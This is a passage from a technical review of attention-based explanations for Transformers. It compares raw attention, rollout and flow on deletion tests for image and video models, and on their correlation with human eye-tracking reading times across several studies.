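A correlation of 0.70 with blank-out shows that the scores are good at predicting the effect of replacing single words, because blank-out records how the model responded. It doesn't show that they would predict the effect of removing several words, or that they describe how the model reached its answer. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) concludes that correlations with such measures show nothing about faithfulness, because the measures themselves may be unfaithful, but this seems too strong for blank-out.

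Researchers can avoid the problem by adding an artificial clue to the training data, letting the model learn to rely on it, and checking whether an explanation finds it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) warns that the results of such tests varied with the model and the task. A method that finds a planted clue in one model may fail on ordinary text in another.

### Removing more than one part of the input

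Deletion tests partly account for redundancy because they remove the highest-scoring parts of the input together. If a method ranks "these" and "keys" at the top, the test removes both, leaving the model no evidence for a plural. For text, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the top-scoring share of tokens and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted class.

Deletion tests still depend on the order of the scores, which may put flow at a disadvantage because it often gives words nearly equal scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that methods that spread importance over many words are more vulnerable in these tests, because a little noise can swap words with similar scores.

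*Contribution Weights* (2026) removed tokens from school-level maths problems and measured the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. At every removal rate, raw attention identified important tokens less well than weights that also take the value vectors into account. The comparison did not include rollout or flow.

Three comparisons from 2026 do include raw attention alongside at least one of them, on images and video. The models in these studies divide an image into small patches or regions and treat each one much like a token. The studies used three measures:

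- **Deletion** removes the highest-scoring parts first and tracks the probability of the predicted class. The score is the average height of this curve, so lower is better. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 once a fifth of the image is gone, the score is about 0.18. If it stays at 0.9 until only the last fifth is left, the score is about 0.82.
- **Insertion** starts with an empty image and restores the highest-scoring parts first. Higher is better.
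- **SaCo** divides the image into groups of equal size, ordered by score, and masks each group separately. For every pair, it checks whether masking the higher-scoring group has the larger effect, and gives more weight to pairs with very different scores. It runs from -1 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose three groups have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and masking them changes the output by 4, 1 and 2. Only the last two are in the wrong order, so SaCo is (0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1) / 0.6 = 0.67.

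| Task and measure | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer maps, deletion | 0.367 (final layer) | 0.211 | – | 0.480 |
| Product photographs, deletion | 0.857 (final layer) | 0.770 | – | – |
| Breast MRI, deletion | 0.407 (final layer) | 0.413 | – | 0.512 |
| Breast MRI, insertion | 0.562 (final layer) | 0.565 | – | 0.505 |
| Pulse from video, SaCo | 0.85 (all layers) | 0.85 | 0.84 | – |

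None of the studies tested first-layer attention on its own, although this was the strongest form of raw attention in the verb model.

### Industrial images

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained a 12-layer Transformer to recognise defect patterns on silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into computer chips. They trained it three times from different starting points, and rollout's worst score (0.223, where lower is better) still beat final-layer attention's best (0.340).

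This model is the closest parallel to the verb model, because both are small Transformers trained from scratch for a single task. Its result makes it more credible that rollout's advantage over the final layer extends beyond one grammar task, at least for models of this type.

However, the wafer result depends on how one removes pixels. Jia and colleagues normally set them to zero, which on a wafer map means background. When they blurred the pixels instead, rollout's score in one of the trained models rose from 0.221 to 0.693. Of the four combinations of model and explanation method, the one with rollout fell from first to third. They suspect that a blurred cluster of defects is still recognisable. They did not blur the pixels chosen by final-layer attention, so rollout's lead over it may also depend on setting pixels to zero. Tests on text involve a similar choice, because a researcher can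 delete a word, mask it or replace it with another that fits the sentence.

The results were different on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of products and materials such as metal nuts and carpet, some with defects. Here the Transformer had already been trained on a large collection of general images. Rollout still did better than final-layer attention, but its score of 0.770 was now the worst of the four combinations. The other three, which used gradient-based heat maps for different networks, scored between 0.413 and 0.671. Jia and colleagues trained each model only once on these photographs and did not report a score for a random order, so rollout's 0.770 is hard to interpret.

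Rollout's heat maps nevertheless overlapped with the real defects more than those of the other three combinations. An engineer would probably have found them the most convincing, even though removing the highlighted areas had relatively little effect on the prediction. The same could happen with text if rollout highlighted "key" when the model relied on "cabinets".

RISE, a more laborious method, did better than rollout on both datasets. It covers random parts of the image 4,000 times and records how the output changes. With the same Transformers, it scored 0.093 on the wafer maps and 0.656 on the photographs. This is not surprising, since RISE and the deletion test both measure the response to missing pixels. A sentence has far fewer words than a wafer map has pixels, so for text it is often practical to test directly how the words affect the output.

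### Breast scans

The advantage disappeared in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a study of breast MRI. The study used a pretrained image model to process each scan slice by slice and a second Transformer to combine the slices. On 116 test scans, final-layer attention and rollout scored almost the same. Both beat a random order on deletion, but their lead on insertion was within the margin of error.

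The experiment's design may partly explain the tie. Poolpol and colleagues multiplied both kinds of heat map by the same slice weights, so the two methods could differ only in how they ranked patches within a slice. The classifier was also right only 57% of the time, with three possible answers. They argue that this doesn't matter because a faithful explanation should reflect what a model does even when it is wrong. That is correct in principle, but an unsure model's confidence has less room to fall, which makes differences between methods harder to detect.

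The result resembles the one for DistilBERT, another pretrained model in which rollout was at best slightly better than the final layer. Rollout's largest gains so far have come from small models trained from scratch. With so few studies, this could be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a pretrained language model would show the verb model's improvement from 0.29 to 0.71.

Poolpol and colleagues removed patches by blocking attention to them, so that no artificial colour entered the model. When they painted patches black instead, the gradient-based methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, close to the 0.355 for a random order. With blocked attention, the methods scored between 0.336 and 0.447, compared with 0.512 for a random order. The removal method can therefore hide real differences between methods. Blocking attention also works for text, and Hase and colleagues included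 it among their methods for blanking out words. Repeating the 2020 test with blocked attention would show how far the original correlations depend on the unknown-word token.

### Pulse from video

*Explaining RhythmFormer* (Chen and Nordling, 2026) studies a Transformer that estimates a person's pulse from tiny colour changes in a video of the face. Of the three studies, only this one includes flow. On 141 clips of 12 people, the median SaCo scores of raw attention, rollout and flow were practically the same. Beyond Intuition, which adds value vectors and gradients to rollout, scored 0.92.

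The raw scores may have tied partly because they came from all six attention layers instead of only the last. Rollout is partly a sum of the layers' separate weights, so averaging the layers can give similar results. If this also holds for text, a simple average would provide some of the benefit attributed to rollout. The test also required coarser distinctions than words in a sentence do. It divided the image into only eight groups, and a method could do well just by separating the face from the background.

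The model uses sparse attention, in which each region attends only to a selected few and gives all others a weight of zero. Chen and Nordling found that rollout restored every link that at least one layer had removed. These restored links made up about 48% of rollout's weight between different regions. Chen and Nordling call this leakage and say it moved some of the score away from the skin, the only place where a pulse is visible.

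But rollout is meant to trace indirect routes, so a restored link is not necessarily a mistake. The tied SaCo scores suggest that the restored links neither improved nor reduced faithfulness. Some language models for long texts also restrict which tokens can attend to each other. In such a model, a word can have a high rollout score even if the final position never attended to it directly, and the score alone can't show whether the word's information reached that position through other tokens.

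## Does attention flow match human reading better than raw attention?

Attention flow has its clearest lead over raw attention in eye-tracking studies, which compare word scores with the behaviour of human readers rather than with the model's response, as deletion tests do. In 2022, Brandl and colleagues found that flow agreed with reading times far better than the last layer's raw attention did. But a simple list of word frequencies agreed slightly better than flow on one of their two sets of texts, so it isn't clear what this agreement means.

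### What reading times measure

According to *A study on surprisal and semantic relatedness for eye-tracking data prediction*, the first fixation on a word mostly reflects how easily the reader recognises it, while total fixation time also reflects the effort of fitting it into the sentence. Neither directly measures the word's importance, so agreement with reading times is only indirect evidence that an explanation is plausible.

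A match with human reading times is even weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the reading times are the same whichever model a researcher wants to explain. Suppose one classifier relies on "key" in "the key to the cabinets" and another relies on "cabinets". Faithful explanations of the two would have to differ, so they couldn't both match the same readers. Morger, Brandl and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance* that such comparisons show how well a method mimics people, not how well it represents a model's internal workings. Like most researchers in this area, they mainly want to know whether language models process text as people do.

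### Film reviews and biographies

The 2022 study used two parts of ZuCo, a corpus that Hollenstein and colleagues recorded with 12 readers. One part has 400 sentences from film reviews, and the other has 407 Wikipedia sentences about notable people. Readers saw one full sentence at a time and pressed a button to see the next.

For the Wikipedia sentences, readers knew in advance which relation to look for, such as a person's employer or an award. After each sentence, they said whether it contained that relation, and were right 93% of the time. For the film reviews, they had to rate the film for only 47 of the 400 sentences. Brandl and colleagues describe both parts as task-specific reading, but Hollenstein and colleagues classify the film reviews as normal reading. Therefore, only the Wikipedia part tests how people read with a particular goal.

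Brandl and colleagues computed attention flow for BERT, RoBERTa and T5, a Transformer that combines an encoder with a decoder. Raw attention was the average over all heads of the last layer. They also included several comparisons that don't involve a large language model:

- **The E-Z Reader** is a model of eye movements from cognitive psychology. As *New Perspectives on Serialism and Parallelism in Oculomotor Control During Reading* explains, it processes one word at a time. It first checks how familiar the word is, which depends on the word's frequency and on how predictable it is from the preceding text. When this check is complete, the model starts to plan the next eye movement. It then finishes identifying the word and moves its attention to the next one. Long words take more time because some of their letters are further from the centre of vision.
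- **The word-frequency baseline** scores each word by the negative logarithm of its probability in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Rare words get high scores.
- **Two shallow networks**, trained from scratch on the same tasks, provide relevance scores. One is a convolutional network (CNN), which looks at sequences of three to five words, and the other has a single attention layer. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the words.

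The table shows the Spearman correlations with total fixation time, calculated over the words of all sentences together:

| Source of the scores | Film reviews | Relations in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, flow from the last layer | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| BERT, flow from the first layer | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| BERT, raw attention in the last layer | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa, flow from the last layer | 0.51 | 0.41 |
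| RoBERTa, raw attention in the last layer | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| T5, flow from the last layer | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| T5, raw attention in the last layer | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Word frequency | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Shallow attention network, relevance | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| CNN, relevance | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Flow correlates with human reading much more strongly than last-layer raw attention does in all three models. The gap is about as large when the correlation is calculated for each sentence and then averaged, so sentence length does not explain it. For BERT, these averages are 0.63 and 0.61 for flow, and 0.11 and 0.09 for raw attention.

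Averaging the heads doesn't explain raw attention's weaker match with human reading either. Brandl and colleagues also picked, for every sentence, the last-layer head that agreed best with the readers. This gives raw attention an unfair advantage, because the head is chosen using the same data it is supposed to predict. Even so, its correlations were generally weaker than those for flow.

### The first layer accounts for flow's lead

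The second row of the table makes the case for combining attention across layers, the idea behind attention flow, much weaker. In BERT, flow from the first layer, which has no earlier layers to combine, matches human reading as well as flow from the last layer, which passes through all 12. In RoBERTa and T5, first-layer flow matches slightly better, scoring 0.54 and 0.53 on film reviews, compared with 0.51 for last-layer flow.

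So flow's lead over the last layer can't be evidence that tracing attention through many layers is necessary to match human reading. It shows that the last layer's weights are a poor match and that flow avoids depending on them alone. (*OASST-ETC Dataset* also found that the raw attention of encoder models agreed best with readers in the first layer.)

Brandl and colleagues suggest that the starting layer matters little because flow depends on the smallest values along its paths. In the six-layer example for "the key to the cabinets", the layer 1 weights alone determined most words' flow scores. If the layers that limit flow in BERT are also near the input, adding more layers on top would hardly change the ranking.

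Two much simpler scores, word frequency and the E-Z Reader, matched human reading slightly better than BERT's flow on film reviews, although neither contains any information about sentiment or about BERT. On the Wikipedia sentences, flow did better than both. Word frequency did much worse there, perhaps partly because biographies contain many names. Brandl and colleagues found that frequency overestimates how long people look at proper nouns, which are rare in the corpus used to count words.

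They conclude that shallow networks agree much less with human reading than large Transformers do. This is true of the relevance scores, but the shallow attention network's scores without relevance propagation reached an average correlation of 0.61 per sentence on the Wikipedia part, the same as BERT's flow. A high correlation with readers therefore doesn't require a deep model or pretraining on large amounts of text.

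### Training on the task makes little difference

Brandl and colleagues found that training BERT to classify sentiment and to recognise relations did not bring its scores closer to readers' fixation times. The correlations for last-layer flow stayed at 0.62 and 0.56, respectively. Those for last-layer raw attention didn't improve either, and in BERT-Large they fell from 0.20 to 0.11 on film reviews and from 0.14 to -0.05 on relations. If people and models both concentrated on the words that matter for a task, training on that task should have raised the correlations.

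This kind of training may not have improved flow's match with readers because it changes attention mainly in the later layers, while the match seems to come from the first. There was also little reason to expect an improvement for film reviews, since people were mostly just reading. The lack of improvement on relations is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the flow scores stayed the same, because two different rankings can have the same correlation with a third.

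*Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization* reports a more positive result for trained models on a different task. People read a passage to answer a question they already had in mind, and the attention weights of Transformers trained on the same task predicted how long the readers spent on each word. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because looking for the answer to a specific question may affect reading more than looking for a relation in a single sentence.

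ZuCo also allows a more direct comparison of normal and goal-directed reading, because 48 Wikipedia sentences appear in both conditions. These are the correlations for the same sentences:

| Source of the scores | Normal reading | Looking for a relation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, flow from the last layer | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| BERT trained on relations, flow from the last layer | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 |
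| Word frequency | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| BERT, raw attention in the last layer | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| BERT trained on relations, raw attention in the last layer | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Flow matches normal reading better than goal-directed reading, even after the model is trained on relations. Its correlation with normal reading is 0.69, close to the 0.72 correlation between readers' fixation times in the two conditions. Brandl and colleagues conclude that flow captures general reading patterns but not how a task changes them.

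Raw attention in the trained model shows the opposite pattern. It agrees better with people who are looking for a relation, which might mean that the last layer has become more specialised in the task. The correlations are weak and come from only 48 sentences, so this is only a hint. Some of the difference between the conditions could also come from rereading, because all readers read these sentences normally in their first session and looked for relations in them in the second.

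### Which words flow gets right

Flow's correlation was about 0.6 on film reviews overall, but it varied widely between kinds of words. When Brandl and colleagues repeated the calculation separately for the six most common word classes, flow's correlation was only 0.16 among nouns, 0.16 among verbs and 0.12 among proper nouns. The E-Z Reader's correlations were much more consistent across classes.

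Much of flow's overall agreement therefore probably comes from ranking nouns and verbs above words such as "the" and "to", which readers pass over quickly. This ranking would not help decide between two nouns such as "key" and "cabinets".

Predictability had a similar effect, as Transformer flow agreed better with the readers on predictable words than on surprising ones. Brandl and colleagues used a simple language model to estimate each word's probability from the four words before it, then divided the words into groups of equal size. For the least predictable group, the E-Z Reader still had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 with the readers. On film reviews, flow correlated better than the E-Z Reader only for words with a probability above 0.03.

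This is a serious limitation for an explanation, since an unexpected word can easily decide a prediction. It is less surprising as a result about reading, because the E-Z Reader explicitly accounts for word length and predictability, whereas a Transformer gets no direct information about how many letters its tokens have.

### Human-like scores and decisive words

People spread their reading time over much of a sentence, and so does flow. Brandl and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is highest when all words have the same score and lower when a few words dominate. An entropy of H bits corresponds to an even spread over 2 to the power of H words. For film reviews, this gives:

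| Source of the scores | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally weighted words |
|---|---|---|
| All words equal | 4.09 | 17.0 |
| BERT, flow from the last layer | 3.57 | 11.9 |
| Human readers | 3.44 | 10.9 |
| E-Z Reader | 3.44 | 10.9 |
| CNN, relevance | 2.93 | 7.6 |
| BERT, raw attention in the last layer | 2.37 | 5.2 |
| Shallow attention network, relevance | 2.16 | 4.5 |

BERT's last layer concentrates on a few words, but they differ from the ones people look at longest. In the small verb model, the upper layers had nearly uniform weights. We can therefore learn little about individual words from the last layer of either model.

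To test whether human-like scores also identify the words a model needs, Brandl and colleagues used input reduction. They masked every word in a sentence, then revealed the words one by one, from the highest score to the lowest. After each word, they recorded the probability that a BERT model trained on the task gave to the correct label. In "the film was surprisingly dull", a good ranking would put "dull" near the top, and revealing it should immediately raise the probability of a negative label.

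The relevance scores of the two shallow networks worked best on both tasks, even though they had matched human reading much less closely than attention flow had. On film reviews, the CNN's scores more often ranked an adjective first, while most other methods ranked a noun first. Adjectives such as "dull" often determine the sentiment of a review, but readers don't need to look at them for long.

The readers' fixation times gave mixed results. On film reviews, revealing words in order of fixation time worked about as well as using the order from the E-Z Reader, which doesn't account for sentiment. On relations, the human order worked better than flow, and only the orders from the shallow networks did better. This fits the difference in instructions, since fixation times are a better guide to decisive words when people are looking for something specific.

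These results are good evidence that agreement with readers and influence on the output are different. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness in the strict sense, for two reasons. First, the CNN's scores describe the CNN, not BERT, and presumably worked well for BERT because both models had learned which words indicate the correct label. Second, the test tracked the correct label instead of the one BERT predicted, and the trained BERT-Base models were right on only 76% of test sentences for sentiment and 78% for relations. When BERT is wrong, a score that correctly identifies the words behind its mistake would do badly on this test.

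Brandl and colleagues describe a trade-off in which sparse scores, which concentrate on a few words, are more faithful but less human-like. Sparsity can't directly cause the higher faithfulness, because the input reduction test uses only how the scores rank the words. For example, squaring the scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The new scores are sparser but rank the words in the same order, so the test result would be identical. The shallow networks probably did well because of which words they ranked first. Their scores also differed from the flow scores in the training and explanation method used to produce them, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

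### Results in four languages

Morger and colleagues checked whether the findings hold outside English. They compared BERT models with people reading an English novel, its Dutch version, German science textbooks and single Russian sentences, and with the 30 readers in an extended version of ZuCo. For each sentence, they calculated the Spearman correlation between total fixation time and four kinds of scores, then averaged the correlations.

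The strongest correlations were above 0.5 in every language. German reached about 0.8, while Russian, Dutch and the English novel were close to 0.5. Last-layer raw attention correlated less strongly with human reading than flow did, as in the 2022 study of ZuCo. In the models trained on a single language, flow did about as well as gradient-based saliency, and first-layer raw attention did too in most cases.

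The choice of text seems to matter more than the language. Results for the English novel were similar to those for the Dutch version, but quite different from those for the English sentences in ZuCo. The high figure for German therefore doesn't show that BERT processes German in a more human-like way. The German texts came from physics and biology textbooks, which contain long technical terms next to short, common words, and this may make it easier to predict where readers slow down.

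A second analysis by Morger and colleagues appears to remove flow's advantage. They used regression to predict the fixation time of individual words from each kind of score. R² is the share of the variation that the scores account for:

| Texts | Flow | Raw attention in the last layer | Sentence length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English novel | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1 to 69 |
| Dutch novel | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1 to 60 |
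| German textbooks | 0.46 | 0.43 | 5 to 51 |
| English ZuCo sentences | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1 to 68 |
| Russian sentences | 0.09 | 0.09 | 5 to 13 |

The near-tie is probably a product of the method. The regression pools the words of all sentences and uses each word's share of the total reading time for its sentence. The average share is 0.20 in a five-word sentence and 0.02 in a 50-word sentence. Attention weights become smaller in longer sentences in the same way, so a score that treated all words in a sentence as equal could still predict much of the variation.

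The Russian results fit this explanation. Sentence length varies least in the Russian data, and R² is by far the lowest, although the rank correlations are similar to those for the two novels. The correlations within sentences are therefore better evidence about word scores, and they favour flow over last-layer attention.

### When people mark the important words

Asking people which words matter tests plausibility more directly than measuring how long they look at each word. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*. A webcam recorded participants' eyes while they looked for the answer to a question in a short text, with 126 participants for English, 51 for Spanish and 19 for German. Other people had already marked the words that contained the answer.

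The researchers tested first-layer and last-layer raw attention, rollout and two gradient-based methods on four multilingual encoder models. They did not test flow. They measured how often a randomly chosen answer word scored higher than a randomly chosen other word, where guessing would give 50%. The three attention methods mostly stayed below 65%, so rollout had no clear advantage over the raw weights of a single layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored between 67% and 96%.

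The participants' reading times reached only about 60% in English and Spanish and 70% in German. Webcams record eye movements less precisely than laboratory equipment, which may account for some of the errors. People also have to read other words before they find the answer, and reading times in the English data were a worse guide when the answer came later in the text.

The five methods tended to rank similarly whether the researchers used reading times or marked answers. The two rankings correlated at 0.52 to 0.97 in nine of the 12 combinations of model and language. But first-layer attention tended to rank higher with reading times, so a study that relies on eye movements alone can make it look more plausible than a study in which people mark the important words themselves.

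## Do first-layer weights or simple word properties match reading as well?

In their 2022 study of film reviews and biographies, Eberle, Brandl and colleagues compared attention flow with a weak baseline, the raw attention of the last layer. Flow from BERT's first layer matched human reading as well as flow through all 12 layers, and on film reviews word frequencies did slightly better than both. If the first layer's raw weights also come close to flow, then most of flow's advantage comes from the choice of baseline and little from tracing attention through the layers.

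### The first layer in 31 models

Bensemann, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Eye Gaze and Self-attention*, compared total fixation time with raw attention in every layer of 31 variants of 11 Transformers. They left out decoder models such as GPT-2 and did not train the others further. A word's score was the average attention it received from all positions in its sentence.

The first layer had the highest correlation in 66.2% of cases. Where another layer did better, the first was behind by only 0.055 on average. These are some of the first-layer correlations:

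| Texts and reading task | BERT (uncased) | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| English novel | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| ZuCo, film reviews | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| ZuCo, Wikipedia, normal reading | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| ZuCo, Wikipedia, looking for a relation | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The exceptions included multilingual models and many of the compact ones. ALBERT, a compact version of BERT, had almost the same correlation in every layer, probably because all its layers use the same learned matrices.

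Larger models did not match readers better. BERT-Large has three times as many parameters as BERT-Base but similar correlations with the reading data, and a test across all the model families found no significant effect of size (p = 0.09). Training seems to matter more. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its correlations were lower on all nine datasets. RoBERTa also does better than BERT on many language tasks, so a closer match with readers is not a sign of a better model.

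First-layer weights might resemble reading times because they are higher for rare or long words. The model computes these weights from vectors that contain only each token's identity and its place in the text, so such a match would not require the model to have processed the sentence.

### How sentence length raises the correlations

Some of these correlations are probably too high as a measure of how well attention ranks the words within a sentence. Bensemann and colleagues divided each word's attention and reading time by the total for its sentence and then pooled the words of all sentences. Both shares are larger in short sentences, as in the regression by Morger and colleagues, so the two rankings agree partly because of sentence length. In this invented example, attention ranks the words of each sentence in exactly the wrong order:

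| Sentence | Word | Share of reading time | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| First | 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Second | 1 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Second | 2 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Second | 3 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Second | 4 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Within each sentence the Spearman correlation is -1, but over all six words it is 0.37. Bensemann and colleagues removed one-word sentences because both shares are always 1 in them, which had inflated the correlation. Sentences of two or three words also inflate it, but less. For the English novel, Morger and colleagues calculated the correlation within each sentence, and their best averages for BERT were about 0.5, compared with 0.82 here.

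Dividing by the total for a whole paragraph largely removes this effect, because a word no longer gets a larger share just because its sentence is short. Bensemann and colleagues tried this with data from *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, for which people read summaries of film plots and answered questions about them. With sentence totals, the last layer of XLNet, a Transformer related to BERT, had a correlation of 0.43 with reading times in the first part of the data and 0.33 in the second. Neither correlation was significant with paragraph totals, and many others became much weaker.

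Bensemann and colleagues thought this explained why the original study had reported a coefficient of -0.16 for XLNet. But that coefficient is a correlation across 32 plot summaries between how many of nine XLNet models answered the question correctly and how far the models' attention differed from the readers'. It doesn't compare attention with reading times word by word. The correlation could hardly have been strong, because almost all the XLNet models answered correctly, so the number of correct answers varied little between summaries. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, and the reanalysis is mainly useful as a test of normalisation.

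Sentence length affects the correlations of all layers, so it is unlikely to explain why the first layer's are usually the highest. Morger and colleagues avoided this effect by averaging over sentences, and in most of their single-language models the first layer's raw attention still matched reading about as well as attention flow did.

### Gradients and word length

A different comparison led to a broad conclusion against attention. Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021), in *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing*, compared reading times with gradient-based saliency and with raw attention in the last layer. To calculate saliency, they masked each token in turn and measured how sensitive the model's score for the missing token was to every input vector. A word's total over all these predictions was its importance. They then calculated the correlation with total fixation time for each sentence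 and averaged the results. They also tested two properties of the words themselves:

| Score | English novel | ZuCo |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, saliency | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| BERT, raw attention in the last layer | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Word length | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Word frequency | -0.36 | -0.52 |

Hollenstein and Beinborn concluded that human reading patterns correlate strongly with saliency and not with attention. The table supports this only for attention in the last layer, which usually matches human reading poorly. Their ALBERT result is consistent with this objection, since ALBERT's last layer uses the same learned matrices as its first and reached a correlation of 0.37 on ZuCo, the highest for attention in their study.

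Word length is the stronger challenge because it predicted reading times better than BERT's saliency did on both sets of texts. The saliency scores also correlated with word length, at 0.65 for the novel and 0.72 for ZuCo. Long words tend to be rare and to carry more of a sentence's content, so a model can give them high scores without having information about their length. The correlations for frequency are negative because people spend less time on common words.

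A partial correlation estimates how much agreement is left once word length is taken into account. If r is the correlation between saliency and reading time, s the one between saliency and length, and t the one between reading time and length, it is

(r − st) / √((1 − s²)(1 − t²))

For ZuCo, the formula gives (0.68 − 0.72 × 0.75) / 0.459, or about 0.31, and for the novel it gives about 0.17. These estimates are rough because the formula applies to a single set of words, while the inputs here are averages over many sentences. Still, they suggest that more than half of saliency's agreement with readers disappears after controlling for word length.

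### What remains of flow's lead

*Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks* (Mouratidi and Poesio, 2025) tested flow, saliency and every layer's raw attention on the same sentences, a comparison the earlier studies lacked. It used 300 sentences from ZuCo's normal reading and 407 from the part where people looked for a relation. The models were BERT-Base and Llama 3.1-8B, a decoder model, and neither was trained on the task. Before each sentence, the models received instructions similar to the readers'.

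The table shows the average Spearman correlation over five eye-tracking measures, including total fixation time and pupil size, and a sixth score that combines them:

| Source of the scores | BERT, normal reading | BERT, looking for a relation | Llama, normal reading | Llama, looking for a relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, best layer | 0.69 | 0.56 | about 0.40 | – |
| Flow | 0.74 | 0.62 | -0.11 | 0.05 |
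| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

BERT's first layer matched reading better than its other layers in both conditions, and flow led it by 0.05 for normal reading and 0.06 for relations. In the 2022 study, flow had led the last layer's raw attention by 0.45 on the relation sentences, so most of its advantage disappears when it is compared with the best layer instead. Similarly, in the small verb model, the first layer's raw attention matched blank-out almost as well as final-layer flow did. Saliency loses its advantage altogether, since it was slightly behind BERT's first layer in both conditions.

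Flow's remaining lead is small but probably not due to chance. Each average covers thousands of words, and Mouratidi and Poesio chose the best raw layer after seeing the results, which if anything favours raw attention. But the lead may not come from combining layers, because the two scores also use different positions. The raw score averages the attention a word receives from all other words, including the instructions, while the flow score measures how much could pass between the word and the last token. A first-layer flow score would separate the effects of layers and positions, and in the 2022 study such a score did as well as the full calculation.

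The size of the gap between the two kinds of reading is also uncertain. Mouratidi and Poesio found that the match with BERT's first layer fell from 0.69 in normal reading to 0.56 when people looked for a relation. For the same two parts of ZuCo, Bensemann and colleagues found that it fell from 0.72 to 0.32. They averaged the scores of a word's tokens, whereas Mouratidi and Poesio took the highest one. This difference in method seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the two results for normal reading, which used similar Wikipedia sentences, are close.

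### Does attention add anything to word properties?

Flow could correlate with reading times simply because it favours long and rare words. Mouratidi and Poesio tested this with linear regressions that predicted the eye-tracking measures from word length, word frequency, word class (function words such as "the" or content words such as "key") and surprisal. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word, so unexpected words have high values. They added one kind of attention score at a time and checked whether predictions improved on the held-out 20% of the data.

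For BERT, all three kinds of score improved the predictions significantly. Flow helped most, with an adjusted R² of about 0.5, and contributed more to the regression than any word property. Only length and surprisal still contributed significantly alongside it. For Llama, raw attention and saliency improved the predictions in all four conditions, while flow did so in only one. Llama's R² with raw attention was between 0.3 and 0.4.

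This is the best evidence that BERT's attention contains something about reading beyond the four word properties. However, part of the improvement may come from sentence length, which Mouratidi and Poesio left out of the regressions. The reading measures and the attention scores are both shares of a sentence's total, so attention can again improve the predictions just by reflecting how long the sentence is. Adding 1/n as a predictor for every word in a sentence of n words would supply the same information without a language model. The omission matters less for the comparison between flow and raw attention, because both were shares of a sentence's total.

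Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, avoided this problem by predicting reading times in milliseconds, and they also controlled for standard word properties. Instead of attention weights, they used the vectors from three decoder models, one layer at a time, and compared them with surprisal. In English, vectors from early layers predicted the first fixation on a word and the time before the eyes first leave it better than surprisal did. For total reading time, surprisal was often as good or better, although it is a single number and the vectors have hundreds or thousands. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, surprisal and similar single-number scores were frequently at least as good as the vectors, depending on the measure.

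These results concern the content of the vectors, so they can't show directly what attention weights contribute. But they fit the idea that early layers match readers because they contain information about recognising individual words. They also suggest that early layers are more informative about other reading measures than about total fixation time, the measure used in most comparisons with attention.

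### The best layer in decoder models

The first layer is a good default for encoder models, but the evidence for decoders is less consistent. *OASST-ETC Dataset* compares raw attention in 17 models with the eye movements of 24 people who read pairs of answers from an AI assistant and chose the better one. Five of the models are versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The other 12 are decoders, including Llama, Mistral and three reward models, which score answers according to human preferences. The comparison does not include flow or saliency.

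For every layer, the researchers averaged the heads and added up the attention each word received. They calculated a separate correlation for each answer, so differences in length between answers could not raise the result. These were the main findings:

- Encoders agreed with readers more than decoders did, and BERT more than RoBERTa.
- In encoders, the first layer had the highest correlation. In most decoders, the early layers did badly and the middle and upper layers did best.
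- Total reading time and the number of fixations correlated more strongly with attention than the length of the first fixation did.
- Model size made little difference, and training Llama 3.1 to follow instructions did not improve the match.
- The reward models matched readers better when they received the question along with the answer, as the readers had.

*Probing Large Language Models from A Human Behavioral Perspective* (2023) reports a similar pattern for a 12-layer GPT model, whose attention agreed with fixations more in the middle and upper layers than in the lowest ones. But Mouratidi and Poesio found that Llama 3.1-8B, which *OASST-ETC Dataset* also tested, matched readers best in its second layer. The two studies used different texts, and only Mouratidi and Poesio put instructions before the text. The best layer for a decoder therefore seems to depend on details of the experiment,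 so picking one in advance is risky.

Word length is also a possible confounder, because its average correlation with total reading time was 0.43. The researchers added up the attention of a word's tokens, and long words are more likely to be split into several tokens. This rule therefore creates some agreement with readers even if the model treats all tokens alike. For example, if "unbelievable" consists of three tokens that each receive a share of 0.05, it scores 0.15, while a short word with one such token scores 0.05. Averaging the tokens' scores or taking the highest would give both words 0.05.

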